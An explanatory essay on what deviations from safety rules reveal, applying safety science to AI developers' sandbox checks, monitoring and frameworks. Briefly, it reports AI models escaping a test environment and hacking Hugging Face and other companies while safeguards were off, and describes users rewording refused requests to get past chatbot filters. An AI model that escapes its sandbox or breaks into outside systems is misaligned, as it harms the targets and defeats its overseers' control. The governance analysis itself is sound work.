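# Rule deviations and workarounds as evidence about AI safety procedures

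## What counts as a deviation from an AI safety rule?

A deviation is any departure from a written rule or procedure, whatever the reason. Safety researchers in aviation, medicine and other hazardous fields have long studied deviations because they provide information about the procedure as well as the person. A nurse who leaves out a step may have learned that it does not work on a busy ward, or may have stopped taking it seriously. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have to interpret deviations too, because some of their staff and customers skip, shorten or work around a growing body of safety rules.

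### The rules at an AI developer

The most public rules are frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will test and safeguard their most capable models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists what these frameworks share, including a timetable for evaluations, conditions for halting development and a procedure for updates.

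Developers began these frameworks as voluntary commitments, and lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as examples. OpenAI keeps a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements, so a departure at this level can also be a legal matter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported one allegation of a legal violation from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and did not do so.

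A safety framework can contain goals as well as rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an account of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. It would deviate from its policy if seven months passed without a Risk Report, but not if it missed a roadmap goal.

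AI companies also have internal procedures below the framework, which outsiders seldom see. Before OpenAI deploys a model, it runs a suite of evaluations with preset score levels that indicate a possible new tier of risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring rule. A top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a set of plans from October 2024 for reviewing changes and handling information, which it called non-binding. They include mandatory code review for production software, and clearance levels that determine which employees may see sensitive material such as training techniques.

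The remaining layer limits users. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) may pause and show its user an approval prompt before deleting a file. A chatbot may refuse a request for help with a weapon. A usage policy forbids certain purposes, whether or not software enforces the ban.

All these rules change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Whether an act counts as a deviation therefore depends on which version of the rule applied that day.

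### One skipped check

The word "deviation" can describe many different situations, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer requires research teams to confirm, before restarting a training run, that the sandbox (the isolated computing environment in which the model operates) still blocks access to the internet, and to record the result. Such a rule is plausible. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Now suppose a team restarts its run without doing the check.

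The engineer on duty may have missed a required step because she forgot it, or because she misread a dashboard and believed that a colleague had done it. Either would be an error, because she meant to follow the rule.

Or perhaps the checking tool crashes on runs of this size. The team writes a short script that tests some of the same connections, runs it and restarts. This is a workaround, a deliberate alternative way to get work done when a rule or tool gets in the way. The term doesn't specify whether the team preserved most of the protection or very little of it.

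A waiver is a deviation approved in advance by someone with the authority to approve it. The team would have had one if its manager had gone to the head of security beforehand and she had agreed to one restart without the check, on condition that somebody watched the network traffic overnight. The team would still have skipped the check, but a responsible person would have known and decided what to do in its place.

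Some months later, the tool works again, but most teams restart first and fill in the record on Friday, and new employees learn the job that way. Skipping the check has become a routine violation, a deliberate deviation that is now the group's normal way of working. Nobody decided on it, and a team that insisted on the full check would look slow.

It may also be that no one deviated, because the rule did not cover the activity. If the developer wrote the rule for training runs and the team was running an evaluation, the problem is the rule's coverage. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for that test, and that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions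 when they hacked three companies during testing. Leaving safeguards off on purpose may be a deviation, the use of a waiver, or something the rules never prohibited, depending on what the company had written down and who made the decision. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In August it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that by November the monitoring extended to all internal uses involving tools. Running an evaluation with tools but no monitoring could therefore be a deviation after the August change even if it broke no rule before.

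### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

An auditor who looked into the invented case might find the same empty field in the record after the error and after the workaround, and a completed one after the routine violation. To describe this difficulty, safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is how the people who write rules think a task is performed, from work-as-done, which is how people perform it in practice. Deutsch (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, takes the distinction from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and applies it to hospitals. Designers, managers and regulators base training and controls on what they believe happens. When staff run into a missing drug or an absent consultant, they get the patient treated anyway and do not necessarily report the obstacle, so the managers' beliefs don't change. Deutsch adds that neither records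 nor observation fully closes the gap, because records depend on the memory and skill of whoever fills them in, and people behave differently when they know someone is watching.

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) gives an example from research on mechanics who service planes between flights. A mechanic may have to improvise because the right part is not at hand and the plane has to leave within half an hour. When he signs for the work, he means that he got the job done. His supervisors don't know that he improvised, and they take his signature to mean that he followed the applicable procedures.

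The distinction belongs to resilience engineering, the study of how organisations stay safe by adapting to conditions their plans did not foresee. The field took shape at a symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited its founding book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, in 2006. *Resilience Engineering*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, calls the book a pioneering effort and notes that it deals mostly with organisations, not physical systems. Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006), in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, contrast the field with conventional safety work, which in their account relies on hindsight, tables of errors and calculated probabilities. Resilience engineers look for ways to make an organisation's processes both robust and flexible, and to direct resources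 before trouble arises, even under continuing pressure to produce. This inclines them to see a deviation as an adaptation before they see it as a fault, which helps counter blame, but readers of their work should allow for that leaning.

### Two explanations and what turns on them

A routine deviation has two broad explanations. On the flawed-rule explanation, people deviate because the rule is unworkable, poorly suited to the task or useless. AI developers have some reason to take this explanation seriously because their rules are new. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. A check designed for last year's models may well test for the wrong thing.

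Under the declining-discipline explanation, the rule is sound but people have gradually come to follow it less. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the next check becomes easier to skip, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalization of deviance. Production pressure, the pressure to deliver on time or at low cost, also leads people to skip checks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds computing work equal to roughly 20% of the work it monitors, so its researchers would always have a reason to want the monitoring rule removed, even if it were exactly right.

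A small case shows how easily the two accounts fit the same facts. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that they would not have to rush. This can be read as correcting a bad deadline or as loosening a rule after breaking it. The review listed four shortfalls, and for three of them Anthropic changed or clarified the text of the policy. For the other, evaluations that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, it kept the standard and began to track the gaps. Anthropic thus used both explanations in one document and decided for itself which applied to each shortfall. It considered the risk minimal in all four cases.

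The choice matters because the remedies are opposed. Managers who believe that discipline has slipped will enforce the rule harder, which can add risk if the rule is bad. Dekker contrasts a model of procedures as orders with a model of procedures as resources for skilled judgment. He argues that pressure to comply makes people demand more evidence before they depart from a procedure, even when time is short. He cites an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After the crew reported smoke in the cockpit, the co-pilot favoured a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early, while the captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the crew lost control and all 229 people on board died. Dekker acknowledges that the right course was not obvious at the time, because the crew did not know how badly the fire had damaged the aircraft or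 whether a landing without dumping fuel would succeed.

The opposite mistake is to relax a rule that was working. Dekker warns that if managers give people more latitude without training their judgment, more of their adaptations will fail. In AI development the loss may be more direct, since many rules exist to keep a safeguard running. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was "potentially a factor" in some of that year's incidents, although Chan did not link the remark to a specific case. In the invented example, a developer that dropped the sandbox check because everybody skipped it would not learn whether the check had mattered until a sandbox leaked.

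Both explanations can be true at once. A clumsy tool may start a habit of skipping a check, and the habit may continue after the tool is fixed.

### Whose deviation it is

Both explanations assume that the person deviating is trying to do legitimate work. Staff at a developer usually fit that description best. They are trained in the rules, know roughly what each is for, and can ask for a waiver. When many of them deviate from the same rule, that is evidence about the rule or the organisation around it.

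Most ordinary users have never studied the usage policy and learn about a rule only when it blocks them. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot which dose of a drug is lethal, gets a refusal and rewords the question. She has worked around a limit for a good reason, and her rewording is evidence that the limit is too strict for her work. Users like her can seldom apply for an exception, though Anthropic does exempt certain trusted users from its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Such an exemption is in effect a waiver granted to a user.

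People who intend harm, unlike honest users, want to defeat the safeguard's purpose. The developer learns that the safeguard was weak if they get past it, or that it held on that occasion if they fail. Neither result shows whether the safeguard suits honest work, so developers study these attempts by other means. Anthropic uses red-teaming (simulated attacks by its own or hired testers), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and intelligence on actual attackers.

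These groups differ in intention, not job title. Anthropic's recommendations for the most capable models also include protection against malicious employees, with controls that apply even to the chief executive. Intention rarely shows in a log. The nurse and a would-be poisoner may type the same reworded question, so a developer that counts rewordings without finding out who made them could loosen a filter and help the poisoner, or tighten it and block the nurse.

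## When does a routine deviation show that the rule is flawed?

When people doing legitimate work keep deviating from the same rule, the rule itself may be flawed. The sandbox check in the invented example would be unworkable if the checking tool crashed on every large run. It would be badly fitted to the task if its designers had written it for a type of sandbox the developer no longer used, and useless if another system already tested the same connections.

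A rule can be flawed even if what people do instead is dangerous. A nurse cannot scan a wristband that a patient has chewed to pieces, but she may harm him if she gives him a drug without checking who he is. Researchers have a lot of evidence that people deviate from rules because of obstacles to following them, but much less evidence that the deviations are safe. Managers need both kinds of evidence before they rewrite a rule to match what staff already do.

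### Dekker's two models of procedures

The theory behind the flawed-rule explanation owes much to Dekker's contrast between procedures as orders and procedures as resources. If procedures are orders, each one is the best thought-out way to do a job and therefore the safest. Following it takes little thought, because workers only have to carry out the checklist that matches the situation. On this view, a company becomes safer by teaching its staff the procedures and making sure they comply.

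If procedures are resources, people have to use them with judgment, because no procedure can specify every circumstance to which it applies. Dekker's example is the checklist that pilots run through before landing. Engineers could automate it, since most of its items, such as lowering the landing gear, are mechanical. But when he wrote, nobody had fully automated one, because landings differ in timing, workload and priorities, and somebody has to decide when to do each item. On this view, a company becomes safer by finding out why practice departs from the written procedure and helping its staff get better at adapting procedures.

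Some evidence supports the view of procedures as orders. Dekker cites a study done for an aircraft manufacturer that listed pilots' deviation from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He also accepts that standard procedures can play an important part in safe work. Commercial aviation is the usual example.

His main objection is that investigators look for deviations in the history of accidents and find them, but crews who land safely may deviate just as often. Suppose engineers skip a check before 30% of all training runs. Even if skipping it made no difference, investigators would find that the check was skipped before about 30% of the runs that went wrong. They would need to know how often it was skipped before runs that went well before they could blame the deviation.

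Dekker adds cases in which people worked safely without written procedures or died following them. Crews on naval aircraft carriers wrote down little of how they handled heavier new aircraft, yet carriers have a remarkable safety record. At Mann Gulch in 1949, the firefighters who died were those who obeyed a standing order to carry their tools everywhere. These cases show that following written procedures isn't always necessary for safety or always enough. We can't use them to estimate how often compliance does harm, because Dekker picked them for their outcomes, which is the fault he finds in the accident studies. A fair estimate would also have to count firefighters who kept their tools and lived.

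In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow every rule to the letter, and the work slows down or stops. Dekker cites these strikes to show that people sometimes cannot both follow the rules and get the job done. In such cases, an employer who relies on normal output also relies on deviations. But a strike tests the whole rule book at once, so it doesn't show which rule is flawed, and strikers have a reason to apply each rule as slowly as its wording allows. The expected pace of work may also be at fault. If an AI developer's training runs stalled whenever everybody did every check, the developer might have too many checks or too tight a schedule.

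### The double bind

When something unexpected happens, people face what Dekker calls a double bind. If they follow a procedure that no longer fits, they may cause harm, and others will blame them for being inflexible. If they adapt without knowing enough about the situation, they may also cause harm, and others will blame them for not complying. The crew in the Halifax crash faced this choice.

The outcome of a single deviation is poor evidence about the rule. A team that skips a check without harm may have been lucky, and skipping it may have been the best available choice even if an accident follows. Dekker therefore wants organisations to study the gap between procedure and practice over time and to train people for surprises. He reports that one airline researcher noticed that pilots under heavy load drop some tasks earlier than others. The researcher proposed "controlled shedding",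 in which the airline decides beforehand which tasks pilots should drop first and trains them accordingly. An AI developer could likewise decide beforehand which checks a team may drop during an emergency. Dekker concedes that researchers still knew little about how to train people to adapt well.

### Hale and Borys's two models of safety rules

Dekker is mainly concerned with the person who uses a procedure. Hale and Borys's (2013) review of research since 1986, *Working to rule, or working safely?*, applies a similar contrast to how organisations make and manage rules. In the top-down model, rules are fixed and comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and managers treat violations as bad behaviour to suppress. In the bottom-up model, workers are the experts. They build rules from local experience, and much of their competence lies in adapting those rules to varied situations.

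*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) reproduces and explains Hale and Borys's lists of the strengths and weaknesses of top-down and bottom-up rules. Top-down rules are written down, so regulators can check compliance and newcomers get clear instructions. However, managers who take the top-down view tend to respond to every exception by adding another rule. Bottom-up rules fit the work better because the people doing it keep changing them. But outsiders cannot easily inspect rules that exist only as habits, newcomers struggle to learn them, and an expert's adaptation can look the same as a mistake.

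Hale and Borys propose to combine the top-down and bottom-up models by centring safety management on monitoring and adapting rules. AI developers could hardly do without the top-down part, since regulators and customers can only check written commitments. The bottom-up part also matters to them, because their engineers may see that a check no longer fits a new training method long before its author does.

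### Reason's types of violation

The psychologist James Reason offers a way to sort the deviations themselves. In *Human Error* (1990) he separates errors, in which people do something other than what they intended or form a mistaken plan, from violations, in which they depart from a safe practice on purpose. He stresses that a violation need not be blameworthy. In that book and in later work he distinguishes several types by their motive and setting:

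- Routine violations are habitual short cuts, common where the easy way differs from the official way and nobody objects.
- Optimising violations serve a personal aim, such as relieving boredom or showing off.
- Necessary violations, which some writers call situational, occur when the workplace leaves people no way to do the job within the rules.
- Exceptional violations are rare departures in unusual circumstances.

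A team that skips a check because its checking tool has crashed and it has to restart its run that night commits a necessary violation. If it skips the check to beat a rival team's record, it commits an optimising violation. Only the necessary violation is direct evidence of a flaw in the rule or in the means of following it. A routine violation may have begun as either kind, so the fact that everyone now does it cannot by itself show that the rule is flawed.

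Reason, Parker and Lawton (1998), in *Organizational controls and safety*, also take the quality of the rule into account. When a rule is bad, breaking it may be correct and following it may be a mistake. Their scheme helps an investigator who would otherwise start from whether the person complied, but somebody still has to establish whether the rule was bad for that situation.

### Obstacles behind workarounds in hospitals

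Hospitals have given researchers the best opportunity to look for such flaws. Many use barcode systems to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer raises an alert if they don't match the doctor's order.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these checks at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff, attended meetings and took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how its medication process could fail. They also analysed a month of logs from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 medication administrations. The logs recorded overrides, in which a nurse charted a drug as given without a confirming scan.

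Researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven of these, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, nurses charted a drug before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, staff took unauthorised steps. For example, some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or carts, or wore them on their belts, so they could scan a patient without going to the bedside.

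Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of them physical. Wristbands were soaked, torn or missing. Batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. A label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode on certain drugs. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications charted and 4.2% of the patients. The researchers found no malice behind any of the workarounds, and they argued that repeating the rules or adding new ones might not reduce them.

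An observer can see a dead battery without asking the nurse what she thinks of the rule, so this evidence strongly supports the view that obstacles cause deviations. But some of the listed causes lie partly with the staff. Some nurses trusted the scanner to catch every error and stopped reading the labels. Others thought that preparing drugs for scanning was the pharmacy's job, or did not know the hospital's policy.

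The check was also worth having. Over a later year, the four hospitals logged 23,828 mismatch alerts after which staff apparently changed the drug or the patient, nearly four for every 1,000 scans or administrations. Dropping scanning because staff overrode it would have removed that protection. The fault lay in the equipment and in how the check fitted the ward, so the remedy was to fix those and keep the check. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, still found that a poor fit with clinical work could easily undo the benefits.

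Clark, Lawton and colleagues (2024), in *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?*, reviewed 27 papers on workarounds to 21 safety standards. They found organisational causes in 25 of the papers, including heavy workloads, poor training and conflicting rules that left staff unable to provide care without breaking one. In one Dutch study, a hospital required clinicians to re-enter a do-not-resuscitate order each time a patient returned, although such orders were valid for up to a year. Some patients returned every week, and the clinicians entered the order only once because they thought repeating it was a waste of time.

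Other cases are harder to interpret. Pharmacists in a British study skipped checks for fraud and for cheaper alternatives because prescriptions rarely failed those checks. The checks may have been useless, but anyone who does a check fifty times a day and never finds a problem will come to think it is useless, even when it exists to catch a rare event. An engineer who has seen a hundred sandboxes pass their test is in the same position, and she has learned little about how bad a failure would be.

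### Security rules and the cost of compliance

Researchers in computer security, a field closer to the daily work of an AI developer, reached similar conclusions from passwords and file-sharing rules. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse challenged the habit of blaming careless employees for weak security. They collected 139 questionnaires and then interviewed 30 people in two organisations. Employees had to remember several passwords and keep changing them, and about half of the questionnaire respondents wrote theirs down in some form. Some met the demand for new passwords by adding a number to the old one, which followed the wording of the rule but defeated much of its purpose.

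Adams and Sasse partly blamed security departments that told staff very little about actual threats. Employees had to guess which information needed protection, and they often guessed wrong. This complicates the case for deferring to the people who do the work, because these employees knew better than the security department how the password rules burdened them, but not what the rules protected.

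Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies for *The Compliance Budget* (2008) about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Employees weighed the effort and lost time against the benefits to themselves and the company, and would put up with only a limited amount of trouble for security. The authors compare this limit to a budget. Each demand uses up some of it, and once it is gone, people are likely to stop complying unless someone reduces the effort required or gives them a better reason to comply.

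If they are right, staff may abandon a sound rule because other rules have used up their patience. A developer that counted deviations rule by rule would then fix the wrong rule. If its engineers skip a two-minute sandbox check after spending an hour on access requests, shortening the requests might improve compliance more than redesigning the check. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who have to approve many mostly harmless actions, also builds up across demands. But the budget is still a metaphor. Seventeen interviews can suggest that people have a limit, but they cannot measure it or predict which rule people will drop first.

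Employees who do not follow a security policy have not always given up on security. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews from a large multinational company. Earlier researchers had usually asked only whether employees complied. Kirlappos and colleagues found that some employees who cared about security but believed they could not follow the official policy devised substitutes that fitted their work, mostly out of sight of managers and security staff. The researchers call this shadow security. They accept that it may protect less than the official policy would in theory, but regard it as the best compromise the staff could find, and advise companies to learn from it before trying to eliminate it.

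In the invented example, the team that wrote its own script to replace the crashed checking tool was practising shadow security. People who take that trouble evidently still care about what the rule protects, which makes it more likely that they deviated because the rule is flawed. A team that skips the check without replacing it gives no such sign. But even a conscientious team's script tests only the connections its members thought of, while the official tool may test others they have never heard of.

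### Whether the adaptation is safe

A workaround can be unsafe even when an obstacle excuses it. Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround might allow, but did not measure whether patients came to harm. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) observed 5,793 medication administrations to 1,230 patients in Dutch hospitals and found workarounds in 66% of the administrations. After adjusting for other factors, they found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

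The result is strong evidence against the idea that experienced staff can safely decide when to skip a check, but it doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors. Of the errors, 78% were omissions, in which the patient did not get a drug, and an omission may point to a rushed round as much as to a skipped scan. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* gives that explanation some support. It analyses the same number of administrations, finds workarounds in 62.7% of them, and reports that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between six and ten in the evening as in the morning. If evening shifts are understaffed, that could produce both the workarounds and the errors.

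The Dutch findings also show that a workaround can be unsafe even when the system is flawed. One common workaround was not scanning patients because they had no wristband. The missing wristbands were a real obstacle that the hospitals needed to remove, but approving the workaround would not have solved the problem.

Industrial studies give a more favourable picture, but their evidence about safety is weaker. In *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026) examined how workers at an American petrochemical company filled rail cars and trucks with chemicals. Fourteen experienced operators wore cameras on their hard hats while they carried out 40 procedures, totalling 1,422 steps. Three people independently compared each step with the written version. They agreed at first on 75% of the steps and settled the rest by reviewing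 the video together. The operators departed from the procedure in 32.9% of the steps. They changed the order in about 15% of all steps, used a different method in about 10%, and skipped or added steps in about 8%.

Ashraf and colleagues then asked supervisors, experienced operators and procedure writers to interpret the departures, and later interviewed four more operators. From these accounts they derived three kinds of adaptation:

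- Routine adaptations are what the group normally does, whatever the document says.
- Efficiency adaptations save time or effort. One operator inspected the next rail car while a bag was filling.
- Safety adaptations go beyond the procedure, usually by adding a check.

The safety adaptations show why simply counting deviations is misleading, since an auditor who did so would mark an operator down for checking twice. Ashraf and colleagues reasonably suggest that if several workers independently make the same change, the cause is probably a practical problem with the written sequence.

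Their inference about safety is much weaker. The operators completed every task, and Ashraf and colleagues take this to suggest that the adaptations were positive. But serious accidents are rare even where people work badly. If an unsafe habit caused a spill once in every thousand fillings, 40 fillings would pass without one about 96% of the time. Forty procedures without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to about 7%, which no chemical plant would tolerate. The definition of an efficiency adaptation also requires that it maintain safety, but the researchers sorted adaptations by how people described them and did not measure the risk. They call the scheme a hypothesis that needs testing in other settings.

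People seldom apply that test, as Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues' study of a Royal Netherlands Air Force squadron illustrates. They interviewed 12 of its 55 members and collected 33 situations in which the unit's goals conflicted, usually because following the rules hindered productivity. In 22 of these, members had developed their own routine. Some routines were harmless improvements within the rules, such as a single digital file with links to all the procedures that crews had to carry. Twelve broke a rule or guideline, and seven of those were invisible to anyone outside the squadron.

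The researchers rated 19 of the 22 routines as raising productivity, four as reducing risk and four as increasing it slightly. Three of the four that increased risk also broke a rule. The squadron's members had checked only one of the 22 routines for new dangers and shared only one with other units. The researchers based their ratings on the members' stories, and they had chosen the squadron because they thought it was good at inventing such routines. Even so, the squadron had good reasons to adapt but almost no knowledge of whether its adaptations were safe.

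The wider medical literature does not settle the question. Of the papers Clark and colleagues reviewed, nine described workarounds as unsafe, six reported no resulting error or harm, and eight found both good and bad effects on safety. For example, a nurse who waits for a colleague to double-check an injection may prevent a wrong dose but give the right one too late. Clark and colleagues conclude that workarounds benefited patients more often than they harmed them, but this rests on six papers reporting benefit against four reporting harm, and on people's perceptions rather than measured outcomes. They also included only papers that took a "Safety II" perspective, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so the review shares the leaning of resilience engineering.

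Workers can also misjudge a danger they know about. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, observed road-maintenance crews and found that some major risks remained even when the crews followed best practice, which is a limit of the rules. With other risks, people knew the possible outcomes but underestimated them. A crew that breaks a rule because it underestimates the harm has not found a flaw in the rule, even if it sincerely believes it has.

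### How far to trust workers' reasons

Most of this evidence depends partly on what workers say about their own motives. Workers are well placed to know their motives, but they also have an interest in presenting their violations as reasonable. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations* sorts social scientists' explanations for rule breaking into four types, one of which is self-interest. *Rationalizing Violation*, by Busby and Iszatt-White, describes a literature sharply divided between those who see violations as dangerous disorder and those who see them as a reasonable way of getting by.

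Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, compared the accounts of 26 procedure users at a chemical company with those of 13 administrators. On average, the users estimated that they deviated 30.8% of the time, while the administrators estimated 19.8%. The three administrators who relied on internal error reports estimated 5%. Managers who judge a rule by such reports will therefore greatly overestimate how closely people follow it. The workers' accounts seem more accurate on this point, since the workers admitted to more deviation than their managers suspected.

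Five of the administrators thought that some deviations were unintentional, but none of the users mentioned any mistakes. The users' accounts were almost certainly incomplete, because people who repeat a task hundreds of times do sometimes forget a step. Nearly half of the users said that they deviated more on frequent tasks because they knew them well enough to improve on the procedure. One administrator attributed errors to the complacency and overconfidence that come from doing a task so often, and both explanations could be true of the same operator.

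Written reasons are no more reliable than spoken ones. The barcode system that Koppel and colleagues studied required nurses to explain every override. For 24,620 (77%) of the roughly 31,800 medication overrides with a usable reason, nurses recorded only that the barcode would not scan. A broken scanner, a smudged label or a nurse in a hurry could each produce that entry. Only three overrides were in the category for staff who did not know the scan's purpose or saw no need for it. Few people will write in an official log that they consider a safety rule pointless, so this low count is weak evidence that staff rarely think so.

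Sometimes a deviation mainly benefits the person who deviates. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, mentions a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. They might have objected to the reporting rule, perhaps because managers used the reports to punish people. But their workaround removed information that the hospital needed, and if asked, they could honestly have said that they had followed the rule.

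A worker's explanation deserves most weight when someone else can check the obstacle it describes. A manager can measure whether a cart fits through a door, and an AI developer can look up whether its sandbox tool crashed on the night a team skipped the check. If the tool crashed on most large runs and worked on small ones, and teams skipped the check only on large runs, the developer has good evidence of a flaw without relying on anyone's account of their motives. The developer would still have to test whether the team's replacement script blocks the connections that the official tool was meant to block.

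## When does a routine deviation show that discipline is declining?

Once the developer in the invented example has repaired its checking tool, problems with the tool no longer explain why teams still skip the sandbox check. If the check still protects against a real danger, declining discipline is the more likely explanation.

Staff seldom see their own routine deviations as a sign of declining discipline. Researchers who study such declines describe competent people who believed they were working safely and could often show that they had followed procedure. A manager who looks only for laziness or bad faith will miss most of these cases.

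### The Challenger launch

The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986. All seven people on board died. Rubber O-rings in the joints of the booster rockets had failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the wall of a booster. A presidential commission learned that NASA had seen damage to O-rings for years. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying in the cold, but managers went ahead.

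In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she chose the Challenger case as an example of misconduct because the commission had listed several broken rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared the three most controversial decisions with NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. In 1985, for example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage, and a manager waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. A launch constraint only required an extra review, and the signed waiver recorded that engineers had done the review and justified an exception, but commission members thought the manager had ignored an order not to fly.

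Vaughan then reconstructed NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. The same five steps kept recurring:

1. After a flight, engineers found something the design did not predict, such as an eroded O-ring.
2. They officially recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They analysed the damage and sometimes made a repair.
4. Engineers and managers agreed to accept the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and returned safely.

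The original design allowed for no erosion of the rings, but after each safe return, engineers judged new damage against the damage they had just accepted instead of the original design. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had seen erosion after 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten. It quotes a booster manager who said afterwards that NASA accepted and expected erosion, so it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

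The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. In *System Effects*, Vaughan sorts them into three kinds. Some were mixed, because damage on one flight followed by several flights without any suggested that a repair had worked. Others were weak, because the damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. The third kind came once damage had become frequent, when engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as they had predicted.

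Money and hierarchy kept the process going. NASA had to fly often to secure its funding, and its engineers saw trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of their work. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a lost booster was expensive, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings". Senior officials knew about the damage but not how uncertain the analysis was. Engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review, but by the top level the case had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's layers hid how serious the problem was without anyone intending it.

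On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but they had too little data to prove that the cold was dangerous. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at lift-off as 36°F. Vaughan concludes that conformity, not deviance, caused the disaster. The phrase "declining discipline" can therefore mislead, because NASA's staff followed procedure strictly but came to accept more damage.

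When Vaughan showed her draft to the people it described, only Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch most vigorously, objected to her interpretation. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because if culture explains every decision, it is hard to explain why some engineers did see the danger the night before the launch. Even if everyone acted in good faith, they might still have acted differently.

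In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam punctured its wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before. The investigators found the same gradual acceptance of a known fault that Vaughan had described in her book on Challenger. This makes her theory more credible, but it was hardly an independent test, since the investigators compared their evidence with her book and she worked on their staff.

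### How practice drifts

Other researchers have described similar declines in which nobody intends harm. Scott Snook, an American army officer, studied an accident over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Princeton University Press, which published his book *Friendly Fire*, gives his definition of practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each group adapts the rules to its own work, which does little harm while the groups work separately. It becomes dangerous when they have to rely on one another and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

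This could easily happen at an AI developer. A security team might loosen the network restrictions because it believes research teams check every sandbox, while the research teams skip the check because they believe the restrictions would stop a leak. Each decision looks reasonable to the team that made it, but together they remove both protections.

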